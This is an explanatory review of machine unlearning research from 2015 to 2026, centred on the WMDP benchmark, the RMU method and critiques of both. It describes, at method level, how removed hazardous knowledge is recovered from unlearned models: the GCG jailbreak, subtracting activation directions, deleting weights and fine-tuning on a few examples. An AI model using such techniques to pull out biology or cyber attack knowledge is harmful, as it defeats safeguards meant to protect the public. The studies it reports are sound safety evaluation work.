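# Machine unlearning as a safety method, 2023 to 2025: the WMDP benchmark and its critics

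## What is machine unlearning, and how was it first tried on language models?

Machine unlearning is the attempt to change a trained model so that it behaves as if chosen material had never been in its training data. The idea began with privacy. When someone asks a company to delete their records, the company must also decide what to do about models that have already learned from them. Researchers later applied the idea to large language models, the systems behind chatbots, where copyright was a further motive. Later still, they began using unlearning for safety, to remove knowledge of weapons or cyberattacks from a model before anyone could misuse it.

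A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts which token comes next. It gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit, and a standard formula turns the logits into probabilities. Only the differences between logits affect the probabilities, so a token whose logit is 3 points higher than another's is about twenty times as likely. The model computes the logits using its weights, which are billions of stored numbers that stay the same from one text to the next. Its activations are the numbers its layers produce while it reads a particular text.

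Pretraining sets the values of a model's weights. The training program feeds the model text from an enormous corpus, mostly web pages, and compares the model's predicted probabilities for the next token with the token that actually follows. It expresses the error as a single number, the loss, and adjusts all the weights slightly to lower it, repeating this over trillions of tokens. Fine-tuning trains the pretrained model further on a small amount of data. One kind of fine-tuning, refusal training, teaches a model to decline harmful requests. The knowledge behind the refused answer stays in the weights, and a jailbreak, an input that gets a model to give what it was trained to withhold, can still draw it out. Unlearning is meant to remove that knowledge so that a jailbreak can't recover it.

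An attacker can do more with a model if they have its weights. Users of a closed model can only send text to it and receive text back through its provider. Anyone can download an open-weight model such as Meta's Llama 2, read its activations and fine-tune it, and the provider cannot recall the downloaded copies.

### The retraining ideal

The term "machine unlearning" goes back to Cao and Yang's *Towards Making Systems Forget with Machine Unlearning* (2015). By then, the European Union's highest court had recognised a "right to be forgotten", and Google had removed 171,183 links under that ruling by October 2014. But deleting a record leaves behind whatever a system has already computed from it. Cao and Yang therefore proposed a standard they called completeness. After unlearning, a system should give the same prediction for every possible input as one retrained from scratch without the deleted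 data, even when that prediction is wrong.

They also wanted forgetting to be fast, and they found a way to achieve both for simple learning algorithms. Many such algorithms use only a few sums computed from their data. A spam filter, for example, may need only a count of the spam messages that contain each word, so the operator can make it forget a message by subtracting that message from the counts. For a detector of malicious JavaScript, retraining took more than a day, while unlearning took less than a second.

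Unlearning became more important in 2018, when the EU's General Data Protection Regulation began to apply. Article 17 gives people a right to have their personal data erased. Researchers commonly read this right as covering trained models too, though Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, note that this reading is still disputed. Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2019), in *Machine Unlearning*, kept the strict standard but reduced the computation it required. They divided the data among several models, so that a deletion request requires retraining only the affected one.

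None of this carries over easily to a large language model, because its weights are not a short list of sums and each one reflects a vast number of documents. Pretraining the smallest Llama 2, with 7 billion weights, took more than 184,000 hours on a graphics processor (GPU), which is too long to repeat for each request. The remaining option is approximate unlearning, which alters the existing model's weights directly to try to bring it close to the model that retraining would have produced. The forget set contains the texts whose content should be removed, and the retain set contains those whose content should stay.

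Even perfect retraining without the unwanted data does not guarantee that a model can't produce similar content. Bogen and colleagues observe that generative models generalise, so a model trained without any pictures of Spiderman might still produce something that looks like him. They distinguish removal, which eliminates the influence of training data on the weights, from suppression, which limits what the model outputs. An approximate method can suppress well but remove poorly, and testing only ordinary outputs will not reveal the difference. The first well-known attempt at unlearning in a language model had this problem.

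### Who's Harry Potter?

In *Who's Harry Potter?* (October 2023), Eldan and Russinovich of Microsoft tried to make the chat version of Llama 2 7B forget the Harry Potter novels. Their concern was copyright, as AI companies were then facing lawsuits over their training data. The books made a good target because the model had learned them so well.

Eldan and Russinovich explain why the obvious approach, running training in reverse to raise the model's loss on the books, works badly. Most words in a novel can be predicted from knowledge of English alone. When Harry introduces himself with "Hello. My name is Harry", for example, penalizing the model for predicting "Harry" mostly damages its general ability to predict what follows "my name is". Reversal also fails on words that do depend on the books. When the model completes "Harry Potter's two best friends are", it puts nearly all its probability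 on "Ron" or "Hermione". Lowering the probability of "Ron" takes many steps, and the model then predicts "Hermione" instead.

So the model needs to learn a replacement, a word that someone who didn't know the books might have guessed. "Who's Harry Potter?" calls this the generic prediction, and most of the paper's method is a way of producing it.

They began by doing the opposite of unlearning. They fine-tuned a copy of the model further on the books, about 2.1 million tokens, plus another million tokens of synthetic discussions and encyclopedia-style entries about them. This "reinforced" copy sees Harry Potter everywhere. Given "His best friends were", with no mention of the series, it continues with Ron and Hermione. Tokens whose logits rise between the original (baseline) model and the reinforced copy are therefore the ones tied to the books, and the method pushes those down:

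v_generic = v_baseline − a × ReLU(v_reinforced − v_baseline)

Each v is the full list of logits for the next token, and a is a positive number that sets the size of the adjustment. ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero, so a token whose logit fell in the reinforced copy does not have its logit raised in return.

An invented example shows the arithmetic. Suppose "Ron" has a logit of 10 in the baseline model and 13 in the reinforced copy, "Tom" has 7 in both, and a is 2. The new logit for "Ron" is 10 − 2 × 3 = 4. "Tom" keeps its 7 and becomes the generic prediction. (The real run used a = 5, which would have sent "Ron" to −5.)

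The formula can fail in two ways. When the baseline model already gives "Ron" a very high probability, reinforcement hardly changes it, so there is little to subtract. Sometimes the reinforced copy, which has learned more of the plot, shifts probability from "Ron" to "Hermione" in a particular scene. The formula then lowers the score for "Hermione" and leaves "Ron" as the most likely answer. Used alone, the formula did not change the model's response to a basic prompt about Harry's best friends.

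The method therefore also uses a dictionary of about 1,500 entries. The researchers gave GPT-4, OpenAI's model, passages from the books and had it list expressions specific to them, each with a generic substitute. "Hogwarts" became "Mystic Academy", "Quidditch" became "Skyball" and "Harry" became "Jon". The researchers then swapped the substitutes into the text, ran the baseline model on it and recorded the predictions, which they used in place of v_baseline in the formula.

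Replacing names this way led the model to write inconsistent text. If the original text says that Harry went up to someone and said "my name is Harry", the translation replaces the second "Harry" with "Jon", and the model would learn that people called Harry introduce themselves as Jon. In response, the researchers left repeat appearances of a dictionary term out of the loss and lowered the logits of substitutes for terms that had already appeared.

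The last step was to fine-tune the baseline model on the original text, including the real names, so that it learned to predict the generic token at each position. Roughly 150 update steps were enough. The fine-tuning was meant to break the link between "Harry Potter" and "magic" while leaving both words usable.

Unlearning took about one GPU hour according to the abstract, or two according to the introduction (half an hour on four GPUs), compared with 184,000 to pretrain the model. GPT-4 judged how much knowledge of the books showed in the model's completions of 300 prompts. This "familiarity" score fell from 0.290 to 0.007 after 80 steps. General ability fell only slightly, with accuracy going from 0.577 to 0.560 on HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible continuations, and from 0.440 to 0.416 on ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions. When asked who Harry Potter is, the new model described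 a British actor, writer and director.

Eldan and Russinovich reported some leaks, such as the model still including "Hogwarts" in a list of fictional schools. They published the weights and invited others to look for remaining knowledge of the books. They also conceded that the books were probably easier to unlearn because they are full of names found nowhere else, and that non-fiction, with its ideas and concepts, might be much harder. This caveat matters for efforts to remove dangerous scientific knowledge.

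### What the re-tests found

That same month, Shi, Ajith and colleagues audited the model in *Detecting Pretraining Data from Large Language Models* (2023), using their technique for telling whether a text was in a model's training data. They reported that the model could still output related copyrighted content.

In *The Boy Who Survived*, Shostack (2024) tested the model with ten prompts. Two answers named Harry Potter, and one of these correctly explained "muggle" as a term from the series but credited the series to Terry Pratchett. Two more came close, including one about a villain called "Voldemar Grunther". Ten prompts, with no run of the original model for comparison, cannot show how much knowledge survived, but they are enough to refute the original abstract's claim that the method had "effectively" erased the model's ability to recall the books.

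*Eight Methods to Evaluate Robust Unlearning in LLMs* (Lynch, Guo and colleagues, 2024) tested the unlearned model more rigorously. The model did well on the original familiarity measure, scoring 77% below Llama 2, so the researchers tried to raise its score again. Two jailbreak prompts raised it modestly. Adding the opening lines of the first book, or a summary of the series, to the prompt also raised it. Fine-tuning on 8,000 sentences from the first three books, about a tenth of the whole series, brought the score close to the original model's. The fine-tuning result is hard to interpret because the model may have learned some of the material anew instead of recovering what it already had.

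Lynch and colleagues' change of measure is more revealing. A model gets a high familiarity score only by writing words peculiar to Harry Potter, which the fine-tuning had trained it not to do. Lynch and colleagues instead used 1,239 ordinary trivia questions written by GPT-4, which required no trickery or access to the weights. When the unlearned model had only to answer "A" or "B", most of the gap between it and the original Llama 2 closed. On short written answers, it did slightly better than the original.

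The researchers also used probes, which are small classifiers trained to read a piece of information from a model's activations. On the easier two-choice questions, probes recovered the right answer from the unlearned model as accurately as from the original. On the harder ones, a small gap remained. The wrong answers in the easier questions were less connected to the books, so those questions required less knowledge, and the equal accuracy is weaker evidence that the unlearned model had kept what it knew. Unlearning also impaired the model's knowledge of related subjects, including English mythology and the making of the Harry Potter films. It did work better than the simplest alternative, which is to instruct the original model to pretend ignorance.

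The unlearned model is often said to give the facts again when asked in Russian. The claim comes from Schwarzschild, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking LLM Memorization through the Lens of Adversarial Compression*, whose only evidence is three Russian questions printed with the model's answers, without a score. Asked in Russian who Harry Potter is, the model correctly described a character from J. K. Rowling's novels, whereas in English it had described a British actor. The questions about Dumbledore and Snape already mention the Harry Potter books, so those answers are weaker evidence than they seem, though the model did correctly say that Snape teaches at a school of magic. Schwarzschild and colleagues credit Lynch's team with the same observation, but Lynch and colleagues found that the unlearned model still scored below the original when they translated the familiarity prompts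 into Spanish and Russian. They took this as a sign that the forgetting had carried across languages, but warned that Llama 2 is poor in both. The two results are compatible, since one comes from direct questions and the other from story completions.

A better-supported observation in the same paper is that, after unlearning, the model assigned correct answers about the books a lower probability than before, but still a clearly higher one than wrong answers. A model that had lost the facts should not have rated correct answers as more likely.

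Nobody has a version of Llama 2 trained without any Harry Potter text. Such a model would still get some trivia questions right by guessing, and without its score for comparison, we can't tell how low an unlearned model's score should be to count as forgetting.

### TOFU

Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024) solved that problem in *TOFU* (Task of Fictitious Unlearning) by inventing the knowledge to be forgotten. They had GPT-4 write biographies of 200 fictitious authors, with 20 question-and-answer pairs for each. In an early trial version, many book titles contained "whispers" or "shadows" and many authors were born around 1975, so the researchers fixed birthplaces, birth dates, genres and title words in advance to keep GPT-4's biases out of the data.

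They then fine-tuned a model on all 4,000 pairs and applied an unlearning method intended to make it forget 2, 10 or 20 of the authors (1%, 5% or 10%). The ideal comparison is a "retain model", a fresh copy fine-tuned on only the remaining authors. It is easy to build and has never seen the forget set, because the facts exist nowhere else.

Forget quality, the measure of forgetting, starts from a ratio computed for each question about the forgotten authors. The ratio divides the average probability the model gives to five wrong answers by the probability it gives to a paraphrase of the right answer, with probabilities adjusted for answer length. A paraphrase is used because training inflates the probability of the exact wording. A model that has learned the fact has a low ratio. Evaluators compare the ratios from the unlearned model and the retain model using a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which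 looks for the largest gap between two distributions. Forget quality is the p-value of that test. A value near 1 means the test cannot distinguish the two models, and a value below 0.05 conventionally means it can. Excessive unlearning also lowers forget quality, because a model that gives the right answer an abnormally low probability also differs from one that was never trained on it.

The other measure, model utility, captures what the model can still do. It combines three scores on each of three subjects: the authors the model should still remember, real authors, and general facts about the world. Model utility is the harmonic mean of these nine scores, so a single very low score reduces it sharply. For example, eight scores of 0.9 and one of 0.01 would have an ordinary average of 0.80 but a harmonic mean of 0.08.

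Maini and colleagues tried four simple methods on Llama 2 7B and the smaller Phi-1.5. The first method was to reverse training on the forget set. The second and third did the same but added either ordinary training on the retain set or a penalty when the model's predictions on that set differed from the original model's. The fourth trained the model to answer "I do not know" to questions about the authors it was meant to forget.

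All four did badly. With two authors to forget, the models stayed useful, but none reached a forget quality of 0.05, even after twice the usual amount of unlearning. The test had only 40 questions in that setting, too few to detect subtle differences, so the remaining traces must have been substantial. With 10 or 20 authors, some models reached high forget quality, but by then they were useless. One answered a question about an author's career plans with a phrase that ended in "running running running". Unlearning also did more damage to knowledge closely related to the forgotten material. In one run on Llama 2, performance dropped sharply on the other invented authors, less on real authors and hardly at all on world facts.

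Better methods soon appeared. *Reversing the Forget-Retain Objectives*, published in June 2024, reported a forget quality of 0.99 on the two-author task for its method, ULD. By the end of 2025, *Grokked Models are Better Unlearners* (2025) had described TOFU as the field's de facto testbed.

TOFU tests an easier version of the problem. It supplies the exact list of what to forget and what to keep, which suits a request about one private person but is a poor fit for expertise scattered over thousands of documents. Its facts also enter the model through a few rounds of fine-tuning, and later experiments found that knowledge learned this way is easier to remove than knowledge learned in pretraining.

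## How do WMDP and RMU work, and what did their authors show?

The case for unlearning as a safety method is that a model can't reveal what it doesn't know. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, March 2024) made this case when AI companies relied mainly on refusal training, which jailbreaks can defeat. A jailbreak might make an unlearned model comply too, but the model would lack the knowledge to give a useful answer. The Center for AI Safety, the research organisation that convened the project, went further in its announcement, also titled *The WMDP Benchmark*. It wrote that refusals only suppress hazardous knowledge, while unlearning removes it "altogether".

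The argument also covers fine-tuning by customers. Some providers of closed models let customers fine-tune them on the provider's servers, which can remove refusals or teach the model hazardous material. Li and colleagues likewise objected to filtering hazardous texts out of the pretraining data because an attacker can put the material back by fine-tuning. But the provider of a closed model can run unlearning after any fine-tuning, just before putting the model into service, and attackers can't change the weights after that. Virologists and security professionals who need the removed knowledge could apply for access to the original model.

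Researchers needed a test of hazardous knowledge to find out whether unlearning worked. Companies and governments were developing such tests but kept them private, and each covered only a few routes to an attack. Li and colleagues therefore published a test along with their method.

### The questions

WMDP (Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy) consists of 3,668 four-option multiple-choice questions: 1,273 on biology, 1,987 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemistry. The first release had 4,157 questions. Academics and technical consultants wrote the questions, at a cost of more than $200,000, and at least two experts from different organisations checked each one.

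The writers first set out the steps an attacker would have to take. In cybersecurity, these include gathering information about a target, finding a weakness, breaking in, and keeping control of the machine. More than half of the cyber questions are about finding weaknesses and preparing to use them, which is often the hardest part. The biology questions are mostly about agents that could cause a pandemic.

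A public list of the most dangerous facts would help attackers, so the questions cover knowledge close to those facts. Some are about precursors, meaning research that someone must understand before attempting something worse. Others are about a single component of a weapon or a topic close to a sensitive one. Li and colleagues hypothesized that a method that removed this surrounding knowledge would also remove the most dangerous knowledge. Experts flagged questions that were too sensitive, two more experts reviewed every biology and chemistry question, and lawyers checked the set against US export controls. The team kept 122 of the rejected biology questions private and later used them to test the hypothesis.

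Li and colleagues measured chemistry knowledge but did not try to remove it, because they were unsure that the gain in safety would outweigh the harm to a model's general abilities. They had a similar worry about cybersecurity, where defenders need much of the same knowledge as attackers. Biology seemed the best candidate for unlearning because a model could lose, for example, the history of bioweapons programmes without becoming much worse at biology in general.

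### How RMU works

RMU stands for Representation Misdirection for Unlearning. Eldan and Russinovich had trained their model to predict different words about Harry Potter. RMU instead interferes with the model's activations partway through its layers. Each layer works on the activations from the layer before, so if an early layer produces nonsense whenever the text is hazardous, the later layers receive nothing usable.

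The forget set for biology consists of research papers, including those the question writers had drawn on. For cybersecurity, it consists of passages from the code-sharing site GitHub that another language model had rated as detailed guides to offensive hacking. Li and colleagues did not train on the WMDP questions, because they wanted a method that would remove a whole field of knowledge, including facts the questions don't cover. The retain set is ordinary Wikipedia text. The team had also collected general biology and computing texts for it, but RMU worked better when the retain set was quite unlike the forget set, because closely related texts could teach the model what it was supposed to forget.

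Before training starts, the program saves a frozen copy of the original model and chooses a layer. It also draws a random direction, u, which is a list of numbers with one entry for each activation in that layer, scaled so that its total length is 1. Multiplying u by a constant c gives a target, c·u, that stays the same throughout. Training then minimises a loss with two parts:

L_forget = average over forget-set tokens of ‖M_updated(t) − c·u‖²

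L_retain = average over retain-set tokens of ‖M_updated(t) − M_frozen(t)‖²

L = L_forget + α × L_retain

M_updated(t) stands for the chosen layer's activations at token t in the model under training, and M_frozen(t) for those in the frozen copy. The double bars with the small 2 mean squared distance, which is the sum of the squared differences between corresponding entries in two lists. The forget loss pulls the activations on hazardous text towards the random target, while the retain loss keeps the activations on ordinary text where they were. The constant α sets the weight of the retain loss relative to the forget loss.

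As an invented example, suppose the layer had only two activations instead of thousands. A token in a hazardous text produces (1, 2), u is (0.6, 0.8) and c is 10, so the target is (6, 8). The forget loss for this token is (1 − 6)² + (2 − 8)² = 61, and training reduces it by moving the activations towards (6, 8), a vector more than four times as long as (1, 2). Now suppose the same training changes the activations for a token in a Wikipedia article from (1, 2) to (1.1, 2). The squared distance is only 0.01, but Li and colleagues set α to 1,200 for one of their models, and at that value even this slight drift adds 12 to the loss.

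Each training step adjusts only the chosen layer and the two before it. In Zephyr-7B, a small open-weight chat model, these were layers 5 to 7. To unlearn two subjects, the program alternates between updates on biology and updates on cybersecurity. Unlearning takes at most a few hundred updates in total.

The method was first released as CUT, which steered activations on hazardous text towards a direction meant to represent a novice in the subject. Further experiments showed that the direction made no difference and that CUT worked because it made the activations larger. Li and colleagues then replaced the novice direction with a random one of the same length, and the new method did equally well.

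RMU disrupts a model's processing with oversized activations when the text looks hazardous, rather than giving the model a beginner's understanding of virology. Facts stored in later layers could therefore survive. Li and colleagues acknowledged that, because RMU changes only three layers, it "perhaps obfuscates knowledge more than unlearns it".

### The results

Li and colleagues applied RMU to Zephyr-7B and to two larger open-weight models, Yi-34B and Mixtral-8x7B. They measured general knowledge with MMLU, a widely used set of multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects. The table gives their accuracy figures in percent, before and after unlearning. Random guessing would score 25 percent.

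| Test | Zephyr-7B | Yi-34B | Mixtral-8x7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP biology | 63.7 → 31.2 | 75.3 → 30.7 | 74.8 → 34.0 |
| WMDP cyber | 44.0 → 28.2 | 49.7 → 29.0 | 52.0 → 30.8 |
| WMDP chemistry (not unlearned) | 45.8 → 45.8 | 58.6 → 55.4 | 55.2 → 54.7 |
| MMLU, all subjects | 58.1 → 57.1 | 72.6 → 70.6 | 68.2 → 67.1 |
| MMLU college biology | 68.1 → 63.2 | 88.9 → 84.0 | 82.6 → 81.3 |
| MMLU virology | 52.4 → 25.9 | 57.2 → 22.3 | 50.0 → 34.3 |
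| MMLU computer security | 65.0 → 45.0 | 84.0 → 46.0 | 80.0 → 58.0 |

RMU lowered Zephyr's biology score from 38.7 points above chance to 6.2, removing about 84% of its above-chance accuracy. For cybersecurity, the figure is 83%. Overall MMLU accuracy fell by one point, and the chemistry score did not change. Three older unlearning methods did much worse on the same model. The one that lowered the biology score most only reduced it to 43.8%, and it also lowered MMLU to 51.2% and left the model nearly unable to hold a conversation.

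RMU lowers accuracy in subjects close to the ones it targets. Zephyr answered about half of MMLU's introductory virology questions correctly before RMU, and its accuracy fell to about chance afterwards. Computer security accuracy fell by 20 points in Zephyr and by 38 in Yi-34B. Losses in two subjects barely change the overall MMLU score, which is an average over 57. Li and colleagues saw the same effect when they tried RMU on harmless subjects. Removing international and professional law from Zephyr cut accuracy on those questions from 56.7% to 27.8%, but accuracy in jurisprudence, which they wanted to keep, also fell from 71.3% to 37.0%.

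RMU has sometimes reduced general ability more in other researchers' tests. When Yang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Distinguishable Deletion*, ran RMU on Zephyr-7B as a comparison for their own method, biology accuracy dropped to 25.6%, but overall MMLU accuracy also fell from 58.5% to 49.4%. The one-point MMLU drop in the original results evidently depends on careful tuning.

### Probes, a jailbreak and the private questions

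A model can score low on a test and still have the knowledge, as the Harry Potter model had already shown, so Li and colleagues looked for it in three other ways.

Li and colleagues trained probes on the activations of the unlearned models, using half of the WMDP questions for training and half for testing. At every layer, the probes did only slightly better than chance. Li and colleagues took this as a sign that RMU does more than hide knowledge superficially. Lynch and colleagues' probes had recovered much more from the Harry Potter model, so this is a real difference. But probes can read only what appears in the activations, which RMU scrambles, so the result is only weak evidence about what the weights still hold.

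For the jailbreak test, they used GCG, an automated attack that searches for a string of odd text that gets a model to comply when added to a request. They took one biology question and one cyber question and reworded them so that the original Yi-34B refused to answer. GCG broke the original model's refusals in fewer than 50 search steps. Against the unlearned model, it ran for 2,500 steps, or more than seven hours, and produced only gibberish. With only two questions and one attack, the test illustrates the unlearned model's resistance to jailbreaks more than it measures it. The gibberish also suggests that the unlearned model differs from one that never studied the subject, which would have written a fluent wrong answer.

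The 122 private questions tested whether WMDP is a good stand-in for more dangerous knowledge. Zephyr scored about the same on them as on the public biology questions, both before and after RMU. That supports the assumption that removing related but less dangerous knowledge also removes the more dangerous knowledge, at least for biology and for multiple-choice questions by the same writers.

### Fine-tuning and the threat model

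Li and colleagues also tested whether fine-tuning could reverse the unlearning. They used the first release of their method to unlearn cybersecurity from Mistral-7B, the model on which Zephyr is based, and then fine-tuned it on the cyber forget set until the loss stopped falling. The model's score on the first release of the cyber questions rose back to its earlier level. As with Lynch and colleagues' fine-tuning result, it is unclear how much of the increase came from recovered knowledge and how much from new learning.

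The difference doesn't matter to someone who wants to misuse the model. Li and colleagues accepted this and placed the problem outside their threat model, the set of attacks a defence is supposed to withstand. They assumed a closed model, to which the provider applies unlearning just before serving it. They wrote that malicious actors can "trivially" re-introduce what unlearning removed if the model's weights are open. They still saw some value in unlearning an open-weight model before release, since it would stop people from misusing the model as downloaded.

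This limits the safety claim more than the announcement suggested. A closed model's provider can also screen requests and answers, and can withdraw the model if it turns out to be dangerous. An open-weight model's developer can do neither once people have downloaded it, and so has a greater need for unlearning that lasts.

### What a WMDP score measures

The 84% figure is based on a score of 25% for a model with no knowledge of the subject, which is too low. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) found that always picking the longest answer scores 46% on the biology questions. Three language models given only the answer options, without the questions, still scored between 50% and 55%. All three guessed the same 405 questions correctly, almost a third of the biology part, so O'Brien and colleagues set those aside and kept the other 868.

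A model that had never learned the material but could still understand the questions should therefore score well above chance. Models that O'Brien and colleagues trained on data without such texts scored about 40% on the full biology set. RMU lowered Zephyr's score to 31.2%. The comparison is rough because the models differ, but it suggests that RMU overshoots. Zephyr seems to have lost some of its ability to understand the questions and options, in addition to any facts it lost. TOFU's forget quality metric would penalise this excess, whereas a lower score on WMDP counts as better.

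Guessing can also make unlearned knowledge seem to return. *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning* (2025) looked at 28 cyber questions after an attack on unlearned models. The correct answer was the longest option in 52% of the 21 questions where accuracy rose, but in only one of the other seven. The sample is tiny, but some of the apparent recovery may have been in the models' skill at multiple-choice tests rather than their knowledge of the subject.

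Thaker, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, showed how much the good MMLU score depended on the wording of the questions. They replaced one wrong option in each MMLU question with "SARS-CoV-2", a term that appears often in the forget set. The original Zephyr generally did slightly better on the altered questions, but the RMU version lost about 28 points across MMLU and fell almost to chance. One would expect this if a single term from the forget set can trigger the oversized activations. A harmless question that mentions a virus could get a useless answer.

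They also built a filter that recognises and blocks WMDP questions without changing the model. They trained it on half of the questions, and on the other half it lowered biology accuracy to 31.7%, almost exactly RMU's result, with MMLU at 54.1%. It did much worse on cybersecurity, where accuracy was still 39.8%. Every fact was still in the model, so a low WMDP score doesn't show whether knowledge was removed or only blocked. A classifier in another published method had separated WMDP from MMLU questions perfectly by relying on the line that the testing software puts above each question, which often names a "college" subject for MMLU but not for WMDP. Without that line, the classifier was right only 37% of the time.

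Thaker and colleagues prefer to reserve the word "unlearning" for removing the influence of specific training data, and call removing a whole topic "censorship" or "alignment". A given model may never have been trained on WMDP's forget texts, and those texts don't cover everything the questions ask. *SHRED* (2026) reports that keywords from the correct answers appear in the forget texts for 93% of the biology questions but only 46% of the cyber ones. Yet RMU removed about the same share of above-chance accuracy in both subjects, which again suggests that it disrupts a topic as a whole instead of deleting particular facts.

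Li and colleagues acknowledged from the start that even a perfect test of knowledge would not measure the ability to build a weapon. They said that a low score probably means a model lacks the knowledge to help, but that a model with a high score may be unable to combine its facts into a working plan. They still thought knowledge was worth testing, partly because laboratory automation and outsourcing may make the practical obstacles easier to overcome.

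Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) gives results for four open-weight models, including a coding model Meta had not yet released, on WMDP's cyber questions and 40 practical hacking challenges. Llama 4 Maverick had the highest WMDP score, 70.5%, but solved the fewest challenges, seven. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b had the lowest score, 61.4%, and solved the most, eleven. The reversed order may be chance, since there were only four models and the gaps were small, but WMDP scores did not predict how many challenges these models solved.

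Developers still report WMDP scores alongside other tests. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives results on the chemistry questions but cautions that these questions measure relevant knowledge and do not directly test the ability to develop or deploy chemical weapons. Most leading AI companies also run private biosecurity tests, according to *BioTIER* (2026), so the secrecy that Li and colleagues complained about continues.

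WMDP quickly became a standard benchmark in unlearning research. Thaker and colleagues surveyed 72 papers from 2024 and found that 31% used TOFU or WMDP. Some papers relied on WMDP alone, although Li and colleagues had warned that doing so "may yield a false sense of model safety". Researchers were still using it to compare methods in 2026, sometimes in a reduced form. *RepSelect* (2026) started from a version of the biology part without duplicates or questions that test a skill instead of a fact, then dropped questions with long answers, which left 189 of the original 1,273.

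## Did unlearning remove the knowledge, or only hide it?

When an unlearned model answers questions again after fine-tuning on the removed texts, it may have learned them anew. Neither Lynch and colleagues' Harry Potter test nor Li and colleagues' test of their own method ruled this out. Feng, Xu and colleagues argue in *Existing Large Language Model unlearning evaluations are inconclusive* that some recovery tests add substantial new information to the model, which casts doubt on the common finding that unlearning is shallow.

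Two studies from autumn 2024 avoided this problem. One looked for ways to recover the knowledge without showing the model the answers. The other gave the model some of the removed facts and then tested it on others.

### Recovery without the answers

In *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024) apply a strict standard, under which unlearning fails if any method recovers significant accuracy, either without changing the weights or by changing them with data that has little to do with the removed knowledge. They assumed full access to the unlearned model, and for their strongest results they also used the original model. Their tests therefore show what is left in the weights, which may be more than an ordinary user can extract.

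They compared three versions of Zephyr-7B on WMDP's biology questions. One was the published RMU model. They trained the other two themselves, on questions that GPT-4 had written from the WMDP texts. They trained one to refuse using DPO (direct preference optimisation), which uses pairs of answers and raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the other. Here the preferred answer was a refusal and the rejected one was correct. They trained the other with NPO (negative preference optimisation), an unlearning method that uses only the rejected answers. NPO lowers the probability of these answers, but its effect weakens as the probability drops further below its original level, so it does less damage than running training in reverse.

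The original Zephyr answered 64.4% of the questions correctly. The table gives the accuracy of the three altered models in percent.

| What the testers changed | RMU | NPO | DPO (refusal training) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 29.9 | 29.5 | 27.9 |
| Nothing, but they read answers from inner layers | 31.8 | 38.6 | 48.2 |
| The input only | 53.9 | 46.0 | 49.0 |
| Activations, by removing certain directions | 64.7 | 45.1 | 50.7 |
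| Weights, by deleting a small share of them | 54.0 | 40.4 | 50.4 |
| Weights, by fine-tuning on 10 retain-set examples | 61.6 | 52.7 | 57.0 |

The ten examples came from a retain set of general biology papers, so they were not quite as "unrelated" as Łucki and colleagues call them. But ten examples could not have taught the model the answers to hundreds of specialist questions. With 1,000 examples, all three models recovered fully.

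Deleting 0.9% of the RMU model's weights raised its accuracy by 24 points. This result is even harder to explain as new learning, because deleting weights cannot add a fact to a model.

RMU was most vulnerable to the removal of directions. Its random target is the same for all hazardous text, so the disturbance changes little between questions, and a tester can estimate and subtract it. Arditi and Chughtai (2024) had already tried a simple version of this in *Unlearning via RMU is mostly shallow*. It restored a significant part of the lost knowledge but not all of it, and they suggested that a deeper mechanism kept the rest inaccessible. Łucki and colleagues reported 54.2% accuracy for this earlier technique. By estimating the disturbance separately at each layer, they reached 64.7%, slightly above the original model, so the knowledge that the simpler version had failed to restore was also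 still in the weights. Without the original model for comparison, they still reached 54.6%.

The cybersecurity results are similar but noisier, because Zephyr's accuracy was lower to begin with. RMU had lowered it from 42.6% to 27.7%. Fine-tuning, deletion and the removal of directions each brought it back to almost 42%, while changing the input brought it to only 35.3%.

Some results favour unlearning. Reading answers from the inner layers worked fairly well on the refusal-trained model and hardly at all on the RMU model, which agrees with Li and colleagues' probes. Every recovery test retrieved less knowledge from the NPO model than from the refusal-trained one, which Łucki and colleagues took as "signs of deep unlearning". But NPO also lowered the MMLU score from 58.1% to 52.1%, a much larger drop than RMU's. Removing directions from the NPO model cut its MMLU score further, to 45.6%,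 so its low biology score in that test may partly reflect general damage to the model. The refusal-trained model started with the lowest MMLU score of the three, 49.7%, so it was not a particularly strong example of refusal training.

These multiple-choice scores are also a narrow measure, and recovering them does not necessarily make the model a useful assistant again. The testers took whichever of the four options the model rated most probable, even if it would have written something else. When an altered input got the RMU model to discuss WMDP questions again, its answers were often wrong and overconfident.

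### Retraining on T

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, began by defining removal. Consider the question of whether the World Health Organization dates from 1948 or 1949. The answer is 1948. Had it been 1949, the training texts would have been different, and so would the model's weights. Unlearning has removed the fact if nobody can tell from the weights afterwards which answer was the true one. In symbols:

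I(U(θ); Y) = 0

Here θ stands for the trained weights, U for the unlearning process and Y for the answer. I is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. The definition applies only to facts that nobody could guess from general knowledge.

Deeb and Roger estimate how much knowledge remains after unlearning with a test called retraining on T (RTT). They take a set of independent facts, meaning that knowing some doesn't help in guessing the others, and split it at random into T and V. After unlearning both parts, they fine-tune the model on T and test it on V. The fine-tuning can't teach the model the facts in V. But if unlearning only trained the model to withhold facts of this kind, fine-tuning it to state the facts in T may lead it to state those in V too.

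They used four datasets, each with 628 facts in T and 157 in V:

- Years contains events of the twentieth century and their dates.
- MMLU questions came from subject groups chosen to have little in common.
- WMDP-Deduped is what remained of WMDP's biology and cyber questions, 785 out of 3,260, after aggressive filtering for overlaps and for questions that test a skill.
- Random Birthdays pairs invented names with random birth years, which the model first had to learn through fine-tuning.

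The experiments mainly used Llama 3 8B. Besides RMU, they included gradient difference (reversed training plus ordinary training on the retain set) and a method that trains the model on wrong answers. The main results cover only runs in which unlearning reduced accuracy by at most 5% on material the model should keep.

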